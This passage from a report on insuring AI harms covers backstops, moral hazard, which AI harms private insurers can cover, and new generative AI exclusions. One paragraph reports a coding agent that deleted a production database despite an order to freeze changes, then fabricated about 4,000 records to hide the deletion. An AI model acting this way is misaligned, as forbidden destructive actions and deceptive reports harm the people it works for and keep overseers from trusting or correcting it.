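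A backstop agreed in advance could keep insurers in the market, but the comparison with terrorism insurance may exaggerate the danger. Lenders required terrorism cover before they would finance a building, and it is less clear that anyone will require AI cover. Abraham and Sharkey also expect an AI insurance market to develop without a backstop. CSIS replies that if they are right, a backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But insurers who were promised a backstop might sell more correlated cover or hold less capital.

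### The lasting cost of a subsidy

Crop insurance shows how expensive a federal program can become. Taxpayers for Common Sense calculates that farmers paid $52.8 billion in premiums from 2016 to 2025 and received $113.3 billion in claims, or $2.14 for every dollar they paid. The yearly figure never fell below $1.13. Rice growers received $5.23 per dollar and corn growers $1.62.

These figures leave out the premiums that taxpayers paid, so they are not loss ratios. In 2025 farmers paid $6.2 billion of the $16.8 billion in crop premiums. If claims had equaled total premiums, farmers would have received $2.71 for every dollar they paid. Most of the gap between what farmers paid and what they received therefore comes from the premium subsidy, not from reinsurance for bad years. Mason and colleagues put the value of the government's reinsurance for the three main crops in 1997 at only $78.7 million.

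A backstop for AI that charged a fair fee and did not subsidize premiums would probably cost much less than the crop program. But Congress might add subsidies later if small companies found AI cover too expensive and asked for the help that farmers receive. Trout would limit this risk by giving the program an end date, but Congress has extended the terrorism program past its end date several times. A bill introduced in April 2026 would extend it for another seven years after it expires at the end of 2027.

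### Incentives to prevent losses

Government cover can make developers less careful. Suppose a developer is liable for the whole $507.5 million event and could halve the 1 percent annual chance of it by spending $1.5 million a year. Without cover, the spending would reduce the developer's expected losses by about $2.5 million a year, so it would be worthwhile. If the government paid everything above $100 million, the reduction would be only $500,000 a year, and the developer would not spend the money.

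A fee that depends on risk would restore the incentive. Halving the chance would also halve the government's fair fee, from about $4.1 million to $2 million, and the developer would again save $2.5 million in total. This works only if the government can tell that the chance has fallen. In the nuclear scheme, the government charged a fixed amount per unit of a plant's maximum power output. As Trout points out, such a fee could not reward an operator for running the plant more safely.

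Trout also argues that some carelessness exists even without a formal program. A government cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse or leave disaster victims without help, so developers may already expect a rescue. An official scheme at least lets the government charge for that rescue in advance. But the argument depends on setting charges according to risk, which neither the nuclear nor the terrorism program has done well.

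### Certifying an AI event

CSIS recommends that the law state in advance which failures of a foundation model count, how large the losses must be and who decides. Without such rules, disputes can arise like the one between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya malware. They settled in January 2024, a day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

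Even a clear definition could leave room for dispute over which losses count. Suppose a backstop pays when one provider's failure costs insurers more than $1 billion. After a faulty update, insurers pay $1.2 billion to companies whose chatbots promised refunds too readily. If missing logs keep investigators from tracing more than 70 percent of that money to the update, the proven total is $840 million and the government pays nothing. Missing logs also make it hard for insurers to enforce exclusions.

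The crop agreement avoids this problem because the government's share depends only on a company's claims and premiums, so nobody has to certify a drought. An AI program could likewise reinsure an agreed set of AI policies, whatever caused the claims. But the government would then also pay when insurers charged too little or chose clients badly, which is a good reason for it to set rates and supervise sales as it does for crops. Congress would have to choose between a program that leads to disputes over what caused a disaster and one that gives the government control over much of the market from the start.

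### Harms too large for any payment

Some experts fear that advanced AI could help someone release an engineered disease or could escape human control. A government might borrow to pay for a disaster costing several hundred billion dollars, but for one costing tens of trillions it would have to tax many of the people who had suffered the loss. Trout acknowledges that governments could not pay for human extinction.

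For such harms, a scheme could help only by reducing the risk beforehand. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, a fair fee would be $1 billion a year. A developer that halved the chance would save $500 million a year, and the government could spend the fees on safety research. But the fee would depend on a probability that nobody can check against past events, and for extinction the government would also have to put a price on the loss. The government could instead require safety measures directly, without promising a payment it could never make.

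## Sorting AI harms by who can cover them

Most AI harms are far smaller than an engineered disease, and private insurers can probably cover several of them without help. The eight harms below range from one chatbot's mistake to a disaster that the whole insurance industry could not pay for. For each, an underwriter can ask whether one cause could hit many policyholders, how large the total loss could be, whether the insurer can price and verify the loss, and whether policy terms can remove the risk that policyholders share.

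The examples use the hypothetical insurer that covers 1,000 companies for up to $2 million each. Of those companies, 350 use the same model provider. The costs and probabilities are invented, and an underwriter would replace them with real ones.

### Harms that usually strike one company at a time

Suppose each company has a one in five chance per year that its chatbot makes a false statement to a customer that costs the company $5,000. The insurer expects 200 claims a year, totaling $1 million, and in 19 years out of 20 the total will fall within about $125,000 of that. Chat logs make such claims fairly easy to verify. Some false statements cost far more. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued Google for at least $110 million over an AI-generated search summary, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. On a claim like that,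 the insurer in this example would owe at most its $2 million limit.

A faulty model update could cause claims at many companies at once. If the chatbots at all 350 companies each promised 100 unearned refunds of $600, the insurer would owe $60,000 per company, or $21 million in total, as much as 21 years of ordinary claims. The insurer could add a sublimit, which is a lower limit for one kind of loss within a policy. If it paid each company at most $10,000 for errors that began with the model provider, it would owe $3.5 million, and companies would keep full cover for other chatbot errors.

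A model's failure to reach its agreed accuracy is even easier to verify, because the insurer can compare predictions with outcomes, as Munich Re does for aiSure. According to Leung and colleagues, Munich Re charges by volume, so its premium grows as clients use their models more. Many guarantees could fail at once, mainly because many clients have built their tools on the same foundation model. An insurer that offers $1 million per guarantee could accept at most 20 guarantees for tools built on any one foundation model, so that a single faulty update could cost it no more than $20 million.

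An injury from one AI-controlled device resembles accidents that insurers already cover. If a delivery robot in a hospital knocks over a visitor who breaks a hip, the insurer can estimate the cost from many earlier falls. It also has little need to find out whether the AI made an error, since ordinary general liability insurance covers injuries for which the hospital is liable, whatever equipment it was using. A software defect could make every robot of that type dangerous, but the manufacturer could recall the robots or fix the software after the first few accidents.

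### Harms that a common tool or ruling can link

Hiring discrimination resembles these separate harms when each company screens job applicants in its own way. If each of the 1,000 companies has a 1 percent chance per year of a $300,000 discrimination claim, the insurer expects ten claims a year, or $3 million. In a 1-in-200 year it would have about 19 claims, or $5.7 million.

Now suppose 400 of the companies buy the same AI hiring tool, and a court finds its rankings unlawful. If each company faces a $300,000 claim, the insurer owes $120 million. If only 20 companies used the tool, the insurer would still owe $6 million, more than it would owe in a 1-in-200 year if claims were separate. So bias claims can become a shared risk when only about 2 percent of an insurer's clients use the same tool, if the chance of such a ruling is more than 1 in 200 per year.

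Leung and colleagues consider bias insurable if companies have good controls, but they are unsure whether the losses are independent, whether insurers can estimate them and whether buyers can afford the premium. An insurer can ask which tool each client uses and limit its total payments for any one tool. This works less well when lawsuits arrive years later, because the insurer may have sold several more years of cover by then.

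Private insurers can cover copyright claims against most users of AI, but developers will probably have to pay much of the cost of claims against them. A shop that publishes an AI-generated advertisement copying someone's photograph faces a modest claim that is largely unrelated to claims against other shops, and its model provider may have promised to pay. Developers face much larger claims over the works they used for training. There are too few developers to pool, and one ruling on training data could affect all of them.

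An AI agent can also damage another company's systems. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database after being told to freeze all changes, then fabricated about 4,000 records to hide the deletion. If an accounting firm's agent did this in a client's systems, cyber insurers would have some idea what restoring the data costs. But insurers generally refuse to pay for deliberate harm, and Trout and colleagues say it is unclear under traditional policies whether exclusions apply when an agent deceives people against its developer's wishes.

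The same incident could also lead to claims on the client's cyber policy, the accounting firm's liability policy and the agent developer's policy. An insurer that sold all three might pay under more than one of them for different parts of the same loss. An attack on a tool for building agents could affect far more companies. In the earlier example, 300 of the insurer's clients used one such tool, and the insurer could have owed them $600 million. A sublimit of $100,000 for each client would reduce that to $30 million.

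Agents might also cause one another to fail, for example by acting on each other's mistakes. Trout and colleagues expect that no more than 50 people worldwide study such failures full-time, so any estimate of the total losses would be little better than a guess.

### Harms that strike many companies at once

A faulty foundation model update is a shared cause of loss. It could cost the example insurer up to $700 million, and insurers have few past cases for estimating how often one will happen. A $100,000 sublimit would cut the insurer's loss to $35 million, but a company that lost $500,000 would bear the other $400,000. Private insurers could therefore cover a small first part of each loss. Reinsurers or investors might cover some of the rest, and a pool or government backstop could cover more if one existed.

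A catastrophe whose losses exceed the insurance industry's capital fails the test on size alone. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer virtually no cover for losses above roughly $50 billion. For comparison, they put US losses from COVID-19 at roughly $20 trillion in today's money. Insurers can exclude such losses, but then their clients and the public bear them, and even a government could pay for only some of them.

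### The likely carrier for each harm

| Harm | Could one cause hit many policyholders? | How large could the total be? | Can insurers price and verify it? | Can policy terms remove the shared part? | Likely carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's false statement | Sometimes, through an update | Usually small per claim | Yes, with chat logs | Mostly, with a sublimit | Private insurer |
| Model missing its agreed accuracy | Sometimes, through a common foundation model | Limited by each guarantee | Yes, by measurement | Mostly, with a cap per foundation model | Private insurer |
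| Injury from one AI-controlled device | Rarely | Usually one person's injury | Yes, from past injuries | Seldom necessary | Private insurer |
| Biased hiring tool used by many employers | Yes | $120 million in the example | Partly, because lawsuits take years | Partly, with a cap per tool | Private insurer with limits |
| Copyright claims | Rarely for users, more easily for developers | From small sums to over $1 billion | Better for users than for developers | Partly | Private insurer with limits, and developers themselves |
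| Agent damaging another company's systems | Yes, through a common tool or flaw | Unknown | Partly, with good logs | Partly, with a sublimit | Private insurer with limits |
| Faulty foundation model update | Yes | $700 million in the example | Poorly | Yes, but clients then bear it | Private insurer up to a low limit, then a pool or government |
| Catastrophe beyond the industry's capital | Yes | Over $50 billion | No | Only by excluding it | Government up to a point, then nobody |

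The conclusion about agents is the least certain, because companies have used them for only a short time and give them more access each year. The one about injuries is the most certain, since it is based on long experience with other machines.

### How a harm can move from one class to another

Underwriters have to reclassify harms as clients change their tools. Bias claims against different employers, for example, become correlated as those employers adopt the same product, and the insurer may not notice until it asks about tools at renewal.

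One mistake can also cause many claims without creating a shared risk for the insurer. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026) gives the example of a miscalibrated AI vision system that approves an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. If all the claims are against one manufacturer, they fall on one policy, and a total limit on that policy caps the insurer's loss. The insurer could lose much more if 50 manufacturers it covers use the same system.

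Lawsuits can move a harm in the other direction. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a class action over algorithmic discrimination, the plaintiff sued the company that sells the hiring software instead of the employers. CSIS treats the case as a test of who ends up as the defendant. If the software company paid, 400 employers' claims could become one claim on its policy, and its insurer would owe no more than the policy limit. But if the damages were more than the company could pay, applicants would have good reason to sue the employers too.

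### What insurers say they cover

To map the market, Leung and colleagues compared their 55 threats with 14 AI insurance products, six older kinds of insurance (such as cyber and employment liability) and six sets of exclusions, which gave 1,430 pairs. For each pair, three people independently judged from public evidence whether the insurer covered the threat, excluded it, or left the matter unclear because the policy neither mentioned nor excluded it. They also recorded when they found no position at all. AI models helped to find sources and check consistency, but people made the final decisions. When the three still disagreed after discussion, they chose the more cautious answer.

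They found a position for only 461 pairs. In 243 of these (52.7 percent) the insurer claimed to cover the threat, in 127 (27.5 percent) the position was silent or unclear, and in 91 (19.7 percent) the insurer excluded the threat. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company claimed the widest cover, for 44 of the 55 threats. Munich Re claimed to cover only 12 with aiSure, because that product's promise is much more specific.

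These figures probably make AI cover look easier to get than it is. If a product page named "hallucination" (an AI model's false answer), the study counted false answers as covered, even though conditions in the contract might exclude most claims. Leung and colleagues therefore call their count of covered threats an upper bound. They also had no claims data, and two of the main AI insurers had been selling cover for less than two years.

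The choice of products also matters. More than half of the 26 products and exclusions are policies or endorsements that insurers created or extended for AI, and a small specialist policy counts as much as the whole cyber insurance market. Many of the threats overlap too, so an insurer's cover could look broader because hidden instructions that mislead an agent have three separate entries instead of one.

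A grid adapted from work by the insurance broker Aon, which compares 14 AI risks with eight main kinds of corporate insurance, gives a very different impression. By CSIS's count, it marks only 13 of the 112 combinations as available, nine as limited and the other 90 as excluded. Insurers would probably refuse many of those 90 with or without AI, such as a patent claim under a cyber policy. The grid also leaves out most of the new specialist products. A company that buys only ordinary insurance should probably expect coverage closer to this grid, while one that also buys specialist AI cover should probably expect coverage closer to the study by Leung and colleagues.

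Leung and colleagues sort the threats into four tiers:

- **Insured threats** include false answers, copyright infringement, leaks of sensitive information, declining accuracy and bias. Several products claim to cover each of them.
- **Silent threats** include employees using AI tools without permission, and attacks that run up a company's computing bill. Older policies might pay, depending on their wording.
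- **Excluded threats** are ones that particular insurers have chosen to refuse. Other insurers may cover the same threat, so an exclusion does not prove that it is uninsurable.
- **Threats outside conventional private insurance** include agents with an unsafe design, companies that lie about their own AI, and dependence on a few foundation models.

In the last tier, they regard only dependence on foundation models as a new problem for insurers. A company can redesign an agent that can read private data, take in untrusted content and send messages out, and insurers have long refused to pay for deliberate lies. But a company can do little to prevent a failure at its model provider, and such a failure breaks three of their six conditions for insurability: independent losses, a limited total loss and an affordable premium.

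They add that the usual ways of reinsuring correlated losses don't fit this one well, because a faulty update has no measure of strength comparable to a hurricane's wind speed. They expect the first responses to be caps on losses from one provider, exclusions, or experiments with insurance companies that AI users own.

The tiers broadly agree with the verdicts in the table, but this is weak confirmation because both apply much the same criteria. Actual insurance claims would be a better check.

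### The exclusions available since January 2026

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that many US insurers use for general liability policies. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes:

| Form | What it removes when the harm arises from generative AI |
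|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

Personal and advertising injury includes harms such as defamation. The forms define generative AI as a machine-based system or model that learns from data and can create "content or responses", including text, images, audio, video and code. Verisk based this definition on ones from government sources and the NAIC, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big "I", an association of insurance agents.

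The definition is broad enough to cause disputes. A robot that talks to hospital visitors clearly uses generative AI, but it is less clear whether a robot's vision system "creates responses" when it identifies an object as a wall. Leung and colleagues counted the ISO forms as excluding only the three of their 55 threats that the public wording directly captures, but they warn that a court could read the forms much more widely.

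The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products and services that incorporate it. CSIS points out that an allegation alone would be enough. If a client sued an accountant over bad tax advice and wrongly claimed that the accountant had used a chatbot, the insurer might refuse to pay. Leung and colleagues counted this wording as excluding 39 of the 55 threats.

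State regulators have rarely objected to AI exclusions. The news outlet The Information reported in April 2026 that they had approved over 80 percent of requests by subsidiaries of large insurers. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* cites data from the company Insuraviews showing that regulators had approved just over 41 percent of filings from January 1 to April 21 and rejected less than 1 percent. Many of the remaining filings were probably still pending, and the two approval rates may also cover different insurers. Regulators' reasons for rejecting forms included overly broad wording, poor definitions of AI and conflicts with new state laws.

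Insurers do not always use the forms they get approved. AIG has said that it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Big "I" explains that insurers often file forms in advance and apply them only to certain clients. About 40 percent of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay when a claim exceeds the limit of an ordinary liability policy. A company might therefore still be covered for a small AI claim but not for a large one.

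The forms are nevertheless spreading. In August 2026 there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). A record may not correspond to one policy, so the number of companies affected is uncertain. By September the ISO exclusion was on thousands of general liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*).

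As of early December 2026, ISO does not appear to have issued a separate exclusion for AI agents. Some insurers' definitions of generative AI expressly include autonomous agents, according to Big "I". ISO's definition probably covers most agents anyway, because developers build them on models that generate text and code. Trout and colleagues criticize it for treating systems that only answer questions the same as systems that take actions, even though their risks differ. Insuraviews expects some AI exclusions to be blanket and others to restore cover for AI use that a company discloses and can audit. An insurer could use the second kind to keep covering separate mistakes by agents.

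### Where the market and the test disagree

The market positions below come mainly from Leung and colleagues and CSIS.

| Harm | Likely carrier under the test | What insurers were doing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's false statement | Private insurer | Eight AI products claimed to cover false answers, while some insurers excluded them from older policies |
| Model missing its agreed accuracy | Private insurer | Munich Re and Armilla sold guarantees or warranties |
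| Injury from one AI-controlled device | Private insurer | General and product liability insurance still generally paid, but the new forms could remove this cover |
| Biased hiring tool | Private insurer with limits | Employment liability insurance remained available, and underwriters were asking for proof of bias controls |
| Copyright claims | Private insurer with limits | Nine products claimed to cover them |
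| Agent damaging another company's systems | Private insurer with limits | A few specialists offered cover, and the response of older policies was often unclear |
| Faulty foundation model update | Private insurer up to a low limit, then a pool or government | No product covered the losses of many insurers together |
| Catastrophe beyond the industry's capital | Government up to a point, then nobody | No private cover on that scale |

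Insurers' decisions mostly match the test when they design products for AI, but differ from it in two ways when they deal with policies they already sell.

**Scattered harms that insurers exclude.** An injury from a single device passes every part of the test, yet CG 40 47 can exclude it from coverage. This is like refusing to insure hail because drought is uninsurable. Without the form, the hospital's insurer mainly had to establish whether the hospital was liable for the visitor's broken hip. The form may also lead the insurer and the hospital to argue over whether generative AI caused the fall.

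Excluding all AI harms protects an insurer whose premiums include nothing for AI until it can work out a price. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re said in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". A narrower exclusion for provider failures would fit the test better, but many insurers lack the client information and logs to enforce one, so a blanket exclusion is easier to apply.

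Some companies will be able to buy back the AI cover their insurers exclude. Munich Re's head of AI insurance predicts "repurchase demand", according to Trout and colleagues, and CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. But Rosanes reported in August that no admitted insurer offered a replacement for the excluded cover. State regulators oversee admitted insurers and their rates and forms, and state funds usually protect policyholders if an admitted insurer fails. Several specialist AI policies come from outside that system, so buyers may have less protection.

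Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers have an interest in keeping insurance easy to sell, but the hospital example suggests he is right about the confusion.

**Correlated harms that insurers may already cover.** Under silent coverage, an insurer may have to pay for AI losses that nobody considered when setting the premium. Trout and colleagues report that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026, mostly under cyber, general liability, professional liability and directors' insurance.

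That estimate comes from an Aon fact sheet and can only be approximate, since many insurers do not know which clients use AI. Aon also earns money by arranging insurance, and three of its employees are listed as contributors to the report by Trout and colleagues. Other evidence supports the general picture, however. In September 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a report that found most insurers silent on AI, which left claims open to dispute.

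Silent coverage is most dangerous when losses are correlated. Suppose the example insurer sold its 1,000 policies before it had thought about AI, at $20,000 a year each, for a total of $20 million a year. One provider then releases a faulty update, and half of the 350 policyholders that use it lose an average of $200,000 each. The insurer owes $35 million, almost two years of premiums, for a risk it never priced. It may also have bought too little reinsurance, because nobody had added up how many clients depended on that provider.

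The companies that insured crops in 1917 knew their policies covered drought, but an insurer with silent AI coverage may not learn what it has sold until claims arrive, as happened to some insurers after the NotPetya attack.

Trout and colleagues want regulators and market bodies to press insurers to end silent AI coverage by a set date. Leung and colleagues propose rules for telling buyers whether a policy covers AI, excludes it or doesn't mention it, because the average medium-sized company may not realize that its general liability insurance has changed.

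Either measure would make insurers look for correlated losses in policies they have already sold. A deadline could also lead them to exclude all AI losses, since that is the quickest way to comply. The 350 companies would then bear the cost of a faulty update, which most of them could not spread, and would also lose cover for the robot and the chatbot. To avoid that, regulators could ask insurers to offer full cover for separate mistakes and a sublimit for provider failures.
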